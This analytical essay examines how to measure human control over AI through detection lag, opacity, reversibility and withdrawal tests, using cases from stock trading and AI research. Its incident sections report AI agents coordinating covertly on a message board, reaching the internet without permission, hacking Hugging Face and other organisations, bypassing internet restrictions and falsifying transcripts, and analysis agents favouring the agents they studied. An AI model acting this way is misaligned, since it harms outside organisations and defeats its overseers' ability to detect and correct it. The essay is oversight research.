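Some people at OpenAI noticed the agents' behaviour well before the attack, according to the company's technical report on the incident. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a test in which agents were using the board, but those on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after the agents' activity had disabled a shared service, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They repaired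 the damage, and tests resumed two days later. The leaders in charge of the response still did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

The information existed but had not reached the people who could act on it. Detection lag therefore depends on whose knowledge counts. If detection means that any employee noticed, the lag for the message board was about 14 days, from the first message on May 12 to the team's observation. If it means that staff understood enough to shut the board down, as they did on July 20, the lag was 69 days. For the opacity threshold, detection should mean that someone with the authority and understanding to intervene knows what happened.

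Three incidents from 2026 have dates that allow a rough calculation:

- OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face on July 11, and OpenAI traced it to them on July 20.
- An OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, and the Australian government learned of it on September 10.
- Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Meta has also said that one of its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

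| Incident | Who learned of it | Lag | Time in which people could still undo the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI | 9 days | About a day to stop the attack spreading, longer to replace stolen passwords |
| Medicare portal | The Australian government | 84 days | Probably none for the exposure itself, longer to warn anyone affected |
| Anthropic's tests | The public | 91 to 120 days for the earliest breach | Depends on what the models took or changed |

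The lags end at different events. OpenAI may have known about the Medicare files before it told the government, and Anthropic may have known about its breaches, and warned the organisations, before it told the public. Only the Hugging Face lag ends when the developer found out. For those harmed, the date they find out matters more, since the Australian government could not check its portal for a breach it had not heard of.

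The last column gives rough judgements, and the one for the Hugging Face case has the best evidence. The agents first ran commands on the company's servers on July 11 and had administrator-level access to several groups of them by July 12. OpenAI would have had to act within about a day to prevent that, but it found out after nine days. Hugging Face noticed first and announced the breach on July 16. It could replace stolen passwords, and had already replaced at least two when OpenAI contacted it, but it could not take back the four private code repositories the agents had downloaded.

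Whether a nine-day lag is too long depends on how much time there is to act. It would be acceptable for a glove contract that the hospital group can leave within 30 days, but far too long for one with two days to cancel. An assessor should therefore compare the lag with the time available in each case, and calculate the share of consequential cases in which the lag is longer. The assessor should then compare that share with the marker of one half, and with one quarter if the cases people miss are mainly the largest.

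OpenAI has since set itself much shorter targets. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, agents writing at July's average rate would send almost 600 more messages in the hour between detection and the pause. The targets don't include the time a monitor takes to detect a problem.

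OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which were not running on those tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach instead of nine days after it. This is good evidence that wider monitoring would help, although OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it already understood. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. Staff received one on June 27, two weeks before the attack, and let the test continue.

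### Why the known cases mislead

These three incidents show that long lags occur, but not how often. Suppose an industry had 100 serious incidents in a year. Companies caught 80 of them within an hour and fixed them quietly, found ten after several weeks and disclosed them, and never discovered the last ten. Anyone working from the disclosed cases would conclude that detection takes weeks, when most incidents were caught within an hour. They would also miss the ten worst cases, whose lag can't be measured because nobody detected them.

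Whether a company discloses an incident also depends on whom it harms. Hugging Face had already announced its breach when OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. If an agent damaged only its developer's internal systems, the incident might never become public. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work. A company that searches its old records carefully will also report more incidents, with longer lags, than one that doesn't. If assessors treated long lags as proof of poor oversight, they would discourage companies from searching.

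Staged incidents would give a fairer sample. An assessor could adapt the planted-error test by inserting harmless signs of misbehaviour into an organisation's records at random times, and note when someone with the power to intervene understood them. At the hospital group, one such sign might be a record of an order to a supplier that the system isn't allowed to use. As with planted errors, 20 cases would probably be too few to show which side of the marker the group was on.

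### Oversight that depends on AI

METR judged that its investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI, given the amount of data and the time it had. But the AI agents it relied on made errors. One missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

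Some of the analysis agents' errors favored the agents they were studying. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that an act was plainly deceptive. When METR had another agent review the case, that agent said the first account might have overstated the concern. METR found no specific lie in the analysis but was not confident that it would have detected one.

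Adding another AI checker may therefore catch fewer additional bad cases than expected. If two checkers each miss 10 percent of bad cases and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1 percent. If both run on the same model and miss the same cases, they still miss 10 percent. The analysis agents also chose most of the excerpts that the investigators saw, which gave them agenda control over the oversight.

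An assessor can estimate the AI-dependent share by asking how many cases overseers could judge from the original records in the time available. The result is best used to discount the other measures. Suppose people at an organisation learn of 80 out of 100 consequential decisions in time, 30 by looking at the records themselves and 50 through AI summaries. Staff then check ten of the summaries against the records and find that two are seriously wrong. If the same proportion held for all 50, people would understand 70 decisions in time (30 + 40). But because the sample is small, the true error rate could be as high as 56 percent, in which case people would understand only 52.

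AI oversight can be worth keeping even when people depend on it heavily, because the realistic alternative is often no oversight at all. When OpenAI released Astra externally, it added AI monitoring to every use in which the model can operate tools, which is more than any human workforce could cover. The July incident supports Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that people could not keep up with AI, at least on speed and volume.

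AI overseers can also start making the decisions. OpenAI is working towards monitoring that shuts down severe problems by itself. An automatic shutdown reduces the lag to seconds, and people give up relatively little authority as long as they can restart what it stopped. They would give up more if the monitor also decided what to restart, because they would then have no part in deciding whether an experiment or service continued.

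### Interpretability and better records

Interpretability research tries to read a network's internal activity rather than what the model writes, so it could make up for less readable notes. OpenAI concluded from Astra's results that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Researchers can already link some patterns inside models to particular concepts. This may be enough to confirm a suspicion, but a partial reading cannot rule out a hidden aim. Bengio and colleagues also call for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. This problem affects monitorability scores too, since a model might write differently when nobody is testing it.

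The benefits of better records are easier to see. METR estimates that its data covered just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board, and it could identify the agent that started the board and trace how work passed between agents. Human conspirators rarely leave records this complete. OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing.

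These gains do more for detection lag than for the other measures. The July failure was mainly one of coverage and communication, which a company can fix by switching monitors on and deciding who must receive the alerts. Working out a model's reasons when its notes reveal less is an open research problem with no timeline for a solution. Better logging also gives people more to read, which tends to lower the examined share and raise dependence on AI. People at the leading developers are therefore likely to hear about problems sooner but understand less of what they hear without AI's help.

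Agents can also tamper with the records. METR estimated that more than 7 percent of the transcripts it studied contained entries that agents had falsified. All the examples it found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that agents had altered other records unnoticed. An organisation should keep its logs where the agents cannot change them, and an assessor should confirm this before using the logs to calculate anything.

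## Testing whether people can take decisions back

Suppose AI commits 70 percent of a hospital group's spending, managers sign contracts without reading them, and faults take months to reach anyone who could fix them. The group is past the working markers for economic share, approval and opacity. It has lost control only if it can't take the decisions back, or can do so only by letting its wards run out of supplies. If its board could stop the purchasing system and have people buying supplies within two days, the group has delegated carelessly but can still reverse the delegation.

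The other three readings can still indicate harm even when a group is able to withdraw its AI. Stopping the system won't undo the contracts it has signed, and a board that learns of problems too late may never see a reason to stop it. The group also needs both the means and the right to withdraw. Moon and Boudreaux list the means as human expertise, institutional knowledge, and the bodies in which people deliberate. A group with excellent buyers may still lack the right if it has signed a five-year agreement under which the software places every order.

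### What to measure

Testing for the reversibility threshold takes five readings, shown here with invented figures for the hospital group.

| Measure | Definition | Purchasing at the hospital group |
|---|---|---|
| Switch-off time | Time from the order to stop until the AI makes no more decisions | 3 hours |
| Restoration time | Time from then until people run the function at an agreed minimum level | 1 day for urgent supplies, over 8 weeks for everything |
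| Tolerable gap | How long those who depend on the function can go without it | 12 days for gloves |
| Withdrawal cost | Extra spending and losses caused by stopping | $200,000 a year for two more buyers, plus delays |
| Skill reserve | People who can do the work without AI, compared with the number needed | 2 of 4 |

Both restoration times come from the same office. The system signs about 16 contracts every working day, and a trained buyer can handle four. The group needs four buyers but has only two, so the backlog grows by eight contracts a day. If hiring and training two more takes eight weeks, 320 contracts will be waiting when they start, and the four buyers won't be able to clear them because new contracts will take all their time. But if patients depend on only five of the 16 daily contracts, the two current buyers can handle those from the first day and delay less urgent purchases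 such as office furniture.

The result therefore depends on the agreed minimum, so the assessor should write that minimum down before the test. Otherwise the organisation may wait for the results and choose a minimum that it met.

The cost of withdrawing an AI system affects whether anyone would use the power to do so, although it isn't part of the threshold. A board might drop a system over a minor problem such as torn gloves if doing so cost $50,000, but would probably wait for a scandal if it cost $5 million.

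### A withdrawal test

An organisation could take these readings by switching its AI off on purpose. A cautious hospital group would begin at one hospital, with office supplies before medicines, and proceed roughly as follows:

1. Write down the least the function must deliver and the longest gap that people can bear.
2. List every AI system involved, including those inside suppliers' software, and the model that each one runs on.
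3. Have the person with the authority to stop the AI give the order without warning the staff who operate it, and time the shutdown. Check the bank account and the suppliers' order books as well as the control screen, because orders may still be going out.
4. Let people run the function for at least one full cycle, such as a quarter in which the main contracts come up for renewal. Keep the AI ready to restart in case patients are at risk, but hide its recommendations.
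5. Record the backlog, the extra cost and the time until service reaches the minimum. Plant a few errors to see whether people catch them.
6. Repeat the test with the most experienced staff on leave.

### How a test can mislead

A three-day trial would show almost nothing about whether staff can take back glove purchasing, because with 12 days of stock the wards would notice no difference even if the purchasing office did no work. Staff who know that the AI will return on Thursday can also put off difficult contracts until then. A trial has to last longer than the stock does, and longer than staff can postpone those contracts.

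A group that passes the test now can also fail it later. Suppose another group needs four buyers and has eight who did the job before AI arrived. If a fifth of them leave each year, and their replacements learn only to supervise the software, about four remain after three years and three after four. The group would pass comfortably today and fail in the fourth year without having changed anything. This is why the test is run with the veterans away and repeated every year.

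A backup from a different vendor may look independent of the main system even though both vendors rent the same underlying model. The two systems would then fail together, as two checkers built on one model would, and the backup would repeat the same poor judgement about suppliers.

A test at a single organisation can't show what would happen if every organisation had to take decisions back at once. One hospital group can borrow buyers from a neighbour or hire them from an agency. In what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, every group would need the same few people on the same day. Regulators could examine this by having several organisations run the test in the same month.

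A one-week trial could also exaggerate how much an organisation depends on AI. People who haven't negotiated a contract for two years will be slow in the first week and may be much faster by the fourth. The assessor should therefore report how performance changed during the test along with the average.

### The pauses of 2026

No organisation appears to have published a test like this. The closest events are from 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their own work on advanced AI.

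OpenAI's summer pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped its most advanced models from running on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then approved other work case by case. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release.

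OpenAI had already slowed development of its upcoming Astra model because of a separate worry that it might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's own safety framework required the slowdown, and that OpenAI told the White House voluntarily.

Work on customer products continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest held-back training run on August 28, but was still holding back some smaller experiments when it published *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1. The company described the cost of its new security requirements as "great" without giving a figure. Outside experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face attack, a separate expense, had probably used $4 million to $15 million of computing. The new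 monitoring also uses computing on a continuing basis, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 percent of the computing it monitors.

The September pause was wider and shorter. After an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on September 20, OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on October 1. That is 11 days after the incident, so the wider pause may have lasted slightly less than 11 days.

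During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, and the company fixed the flaws before restarting. Training resumed without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and OpenAI said it would not resume training the model that had caused the incident.

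The September incident also gives a rare measurement of switch-off time. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were then unsure whether it should have been stopped. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that they ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI owned the model, controlled its software and had every right to stop it, so a hospital that depends on a vendor's system could easily take longer.

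That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was better at persisting with hard tasks, so OpenAI had to weigh that gain against the risk of unauthorised actions. The September reports gave no new release date. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was already on the market, so the decision took nothing away from customers.

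Anthropic first interrupted testing and training after its models breached outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

A longer delay followed without any new incident. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release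 of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, and quotes Amodei on "costly delays". Existing Claude models remained available.

These episodes are good evidence that the people running both companies could still stop training, and in Anthropic's case could do so without an emergency. They are weak evidence about reversibility elsewhere, because the companies mostly withheld future AI and no customer had to do anything without AI. The September pause came closest to a withdrawal test, since it also covered internal use of OpenAI's most capable models. If OpenAI published what its researchers completed during those days and in the weeks before, the comparison would show how much they depended on those models.

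Each company also made its own decisions, and nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic ordered a pause or set the conditions for ending one. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for weaknesses they had found in an earlier review of its systems. The episodes are therefore weak evidence about whether a government could make an unwilling developer stop.

### The pressure not to stop

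In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the competitive pressure against human oversight that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A company can be willing to stop but conclude that stopping alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead.

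Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) acknowledges that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. Anthropic also has public shareholders to consider since it joined the stock market on November 19, eleven days before it announced its delay. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day before settling at around $1.3 trillion.

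The November delay is compatible with the February policy, because Anthropic gave up its promise to pause but could still choose to. This matters to anyone relying on the company to stop, since a discretionary pause depends on who is in charge and how far ahead the company thinks it is.

The pauses count against the strongest form of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in which competition leaves firms no choice. Two leading companies accepted delays, and both publicly called for slower development on the same day in November. If rivals slow down together, each loses less by stopping. But the pauses lasted weeks, and neither company gave up revenue from models it already sold. It would be stronger evidence if a company stopped while it was behind, or withdrew a profitable product. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve later ones.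 That wait will be stronger evidence if Anthropic keeps to it after a rival takes the lead.

Ordinary firms face a milder version of this pressure. If a hospital group spends $120 million a year on supplies, keeping two spare buyers for $200,000 adds about 0.17 percent. That is a small cost, but the group pays it every year and benefits only if it has to withdraw its AI. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that human workers come with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, while AI has few equivalent costs. A manager who needs to save money will be tempted to cut the spare buyers first.

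### How quickly skills fade

Kulveit and colleagues note that an organisation can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, but a person needs years to become an expert, and that expertise can't be copied. A group that dismissed its buyers by mistake could therefore take far longer to rebuild the office than to close it.

Experts' skills can also weaken while they are still working. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, or about 60 fewer patients in every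 1,000.

The study was observational, so something other than AI could explain part of the drop. The centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The margin of error was also wide, from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. The result is still worrying for anyone planning to withdraw AI, because these doctors were doing many examinations without it, so occasional practice may not be enough to preserve a skill. The study also doesn't show whether detection would recover after a few months without AI, which a withdrawal test would need to measure.

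Later work concerns people who never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), the Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one, and were not significantly faster at the tasks. Some people used the assistant to ask for explanations and did well, so how people use AI matters. The experiment was small and tested knowledge straight after a short task, so it is only modest evidence about how AI affects skills over a career. It still suggests that organisations can't assume new staff are learning the work by supervising AI that does it.

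### Outages and exit plans

Outages are unplanned withdrawals of AI. On June 10, 2025, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from their network. By OpenAI's account, failure rates peaked at about 35 percent of requests to ChatGPT and 25 percent of requests through its interface for business software. Full recovery took 13 hours. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT and Codex had higher error rates for 1 hour 57 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026), which labels the incident minor.

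These outages were short and partial, so most customers could wait or try again. They therefore show more about whether people will wait than about whether anyone could do the work without AI. The vendor's label can also be a poor guide to the harm an outage causes. A two-hour outage would be a nuisance to a programmer using Codex, but it could be serious in a system that checks drug doses if no pharmacist was ready to take over.

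A customer can still learn from an outage. The hospital group could record which contracts its staff completed during those hours, which they postponed and which they got wrong. A log of ten such outages would take little work to keep. It would show which functions stop immediately, but not whether people could keep the others going for a month.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial firms to plan for a longer withdrawal. If an outside technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy that lets it leave without disrupting its business or harming its clients. It must document the exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its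 data to another supplier or in-house. The contract must also provide for a transition period during which the old supplier keeps the service running.

These exit rules don't require that people be able to do the work. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications could satisfy them by arranging to switch to a second AI vendor. The bank would be safer if its first vendor failed or raised prices, but it would be just as dependent on AI. If both vendors used the same model, it might not be safer from a failure either. A regulator could close much of this gap by requiring firms to include one exit that uses no AI and to record how long people took to reach the minimum level of service.

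## Two worked assessments: stock trading and AI research

Stock trading is a good first test of the four measures because the handover to machines happened years ago. They now make most individual trades in American shares without a person approving each one, yet few people would say humanity has lost control of the stock market. If the measures indicate an emergency there, they are too sensitive or they miss something that keeps people in charge. In AI research, developers are still handing over the work, and nobody knows how it will turn out.

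### Who decides a trade

No regulator regularly publishes the share of trading that is automated. Industry estimates usually attribute about half of the volume in American shares to high-frequency firms, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, and 60 to 80 percent to automated trading of every kind. Most of this software follows rules that its owners wrote, and much of it is simpler than today's AI agents, but it still belongs in the count because no person decides the individual trade.

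Suppose a pension fund's managers decide to sell $200 million of shares in a carmaker, and a broker's program splits the sale into 40,000 small trades. A simple count gives the program 40,000 decisions and the managers one. But the managers chose what to sell and how much, while the program chose only the timing and price of each trade, which might change the proceeds by 0.1 percent, or $200,000.

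High-frequency firms trade without people, but they rarely keep what they buy. During 14 seconds of a crash in 2010, they traded more than 27,000 futures contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. If we count net commitments instead of trading volume, their machines decided less than 1 percent as much.

An assessor should therefore record the share of trading volume that is automated, which is probably around 70 percent, and the share of lasting changes in ownership that machines decide. Nobody seems to have measured the second share. It would include trades by funds that let a model pick stocks, but not trades by index funds, which follow a rule that people wrote. It is probably well below one half, but that is a guess.

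### Two failures

On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent during the afternoon, mostly within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. The SEC and the CFTC, which regulate shares and futures, published a joint explanation that September. A fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency firms bought the contracts and traded them with one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of that size had taken more than five hours.

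The program used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb, and that proxy failed when machines were mostly trading with each other. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in individual shares went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their earlier values, some at a penny. The exchanges and the industry's regulator cancelled those trades.

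People took much longer to agree on the cause. The futures exchange disputed the importance of the large sale, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader based near London with placing deceptive orders that they said had contributed to the crash.

The failure at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders in American shares, came from a faulty software update. Staff had copied new code to seven of the company's eight servers, and the eighth still held an old function that the update accidentally switched on. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, that server began sending orders without stopping. According to the SEC, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost over $460 million in 45 minutes.

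Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made them fail too. Investors rescued the company within days, and it merged with a rival the following year.

### Limits set in advance

The rules that followed rely mostly on automatic limits that people set. American exchanges now block trades in a share at prices outside a band around its recent average, and pause trading in it for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band. They halt the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, halt it again at 13 percent, and close it for the day at 20 percent. The 7 percent limit halted trading four times in March 2020.

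A rule that the SEC adopted in November 2010 also requires brokers to check orders against limits on price, size and total exposure before the orders reach an exchange, and their chief executives must certify these checks every year. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, but it didn't prevent the failure. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalized under the rule, and it paid $12 million. In 2014 the SEC also required exchanges and clearing houses to test their systems and report failures, but this requirement doesn't cover brokers like Knight.

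| Threshold | Reading for stock trading | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic share | 60 to 80% of volume | Machines' share of lasting ownership changes | Crossed for trades, probably not for ownership |
| Approval | People approve almost no individual trades | How many bad orders the automatic limits stop | Crossed |
| Opacity | Exchanges cancelled the worst trades of 2010, but Knight's losses were final | A count of smaller failures | Unclear |
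| Reversibility | Halts take seconds, and exchanges closed for four trading days in September 2001 | A trial of trading without algorithms | Probably not crossed |

Whether automated stock trading counts as reversible depends on the agreed minimum. People could not handle today's volume by hand, but they could probably run a slower market in which pension funds and companies still bought and sold shares. Investors also coped when the market closed completely in 2001.

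### Why people kept control of the market

The machines mostly decide how to carry out trades for purposes that people choose. Mistakes also show up quickly as lost money, a measure nobody disputes. Knight knew within the hour that it was losing money, whereas a hospital group might take months to notice that its gloves were getting worse. Knight's owners bore most of the loss, which gave other firms a good reason to check their servers.

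The power to stop matters at least as much. When the market falls 7 percent, every firm has to stop trading at the same moment, so no firm loses business to a rival by being careful. The AI developers that paused in 2026 had no similar protection against losing business to rivals.

Stock trading shows that crossing the approval threshold need not mean losing control, provided people set the limits beforehand and can recognise a bad result quickly. People were able to write the trading rules, and machines follow them. The market could still be seen as a mild version of the problem, because people wrote most of the rules after a failure and no exchange could return to its old methods at the present volume. An assessor should record who sets the limits and who can halt all participants, because the approval rate includes neither.

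### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic publishes one of the few numbers for AI's role in a whole field of work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. The company's prototype R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which had listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

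According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, AI at level 3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5 it works without anyone involved. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

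Claude can lead a task without deciding its outcome. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down and fix it. Claude reads the logs, picks one of three possible repairs, writes the code and tests it. The researcher keeps the decision authority if she must accept the repair before it takes effect, but Claude makes the decision if it installs the repair and tells her afterwards. The index puts both cases at level 4, so 26 percent is better read as a rough ceiling on the share of work in which Claude makes the decisions.

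The ratings are also open to question, because Anthropic used its own models to make them from internal records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If a third of the level 4 ratings were one level too high, Claude's share would fall to about 17 percent. If instead a tenth of the work rated level 3 belonged at level 4, the share would rise to about 32 percent. People could settle this by rating a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

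The direction of change is clearer than the current level. The share rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, and at that pace it would pass one half around February 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes another extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027. Both extrapolations use very few data points, and the remaining tasks are probably harder to hand over to AI.

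### The research intern

OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

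Over six months, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. This is good evidence that people remain involved in the longer tasks, but not that they make the decisions.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' text by research phase and found that high-level planning accounted for a minimal fraction. This fits the company's claim that people set the priorities, but it is weak evidence because planning takes few words compared with code. An agent could use one sentence to choose between two experiments and then write 5,000 lines of code for the one it chose.

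### Whether progress has doubled

If AI is taking over research, progress should speed up. Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a newer, more independent and higher figure. After 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in that earlier period, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8.

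*Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document because it includes unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

None of this shows who makes the decisions. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but staff told it that the gains came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Progress could double while people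 still made every important decision.

Speed still makes oversight harder. If a safety team needs eight weeks to test a model and a new one arrives every 32 weeks, it has 24 weeks to spare. If new models arrive every 16 weeks, it has only eight, so delayed testing is more likely to continue past the next model's arrival.

### The readings for AI research

Approval of routine actions has to be assessed separately from approval of major decisions. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. An automated monitor screened every one before it took effect and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people saw about 50 of those each week. Business Today reports that the second system flags one or two in every 1,000 transcripts, which implies that people saw about one in every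 one to two million through this channel.

Researchers also watch their own agents, so people see far more than those 50 cases. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* describes an Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. But the agents may have been waiting for instructions rather than permission. Since paid testers refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands when asked directly, people probably stop few bad routine actions.

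People at both companies still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Nobody has published a test of how well they make these decisions. Their judgement may depend on evaluations that AI ran and summarised, which is a form of agenda control.

People also can't read most of what the agents produce. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian account of the Anthropic study, reports that reading everything from interactive Claude sessions could take over half the working week in some teams. METR changed its view of possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, despite its unusual access. Outsiders know less than METR, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid speeding up other developers.

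| Threshold | Reading for AI research | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic share | Claude leads 26% of the work at Anthropic | How much it settles, and ratings by people | Not crossed |
| Approval | People see few routine actions but make the major decisions | Planted errors in major decisions | Probably crossed for routine actions, unknown for major decisions |
| Opacity | People cannot read most of the output | Share of consequential cases understood in time | Probably crossed for routine actions, unknown for major decisions |
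| Reversibility | Both companies stopped work in 2026 | Output of researchers without AI | Not crossed |

The reversibility verdict is firm partly because few people depend on AI research from day to day. If it stopped for six months, customers could keep using existing models. But stopping part of it is harder than it looks. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, computing by Astra-class models fell 59.2 percent the following week, but increased use by other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

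Human skills and habits also show early signs of changing. OpenAI reports that attendance fell at office hours that several teams held to help researchers with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27 to 9 percent of technical hires between January 2025 and June 2026. The study doesn't establish that AI caused this, but a company that hires fewer beginners will eventually have fewer experts who could work without AI.

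### Combining the readings

An assessor who raises an alarm only when all four thresholds are met would raise none in either sector. One who judges each sector by its weakest safeguard would raise an alarm in both, and would have done so for stock trading for well over a decade. Neither rule distinguishes stock trading, which has long operated with automation, from AI research, where the danger may be growing.

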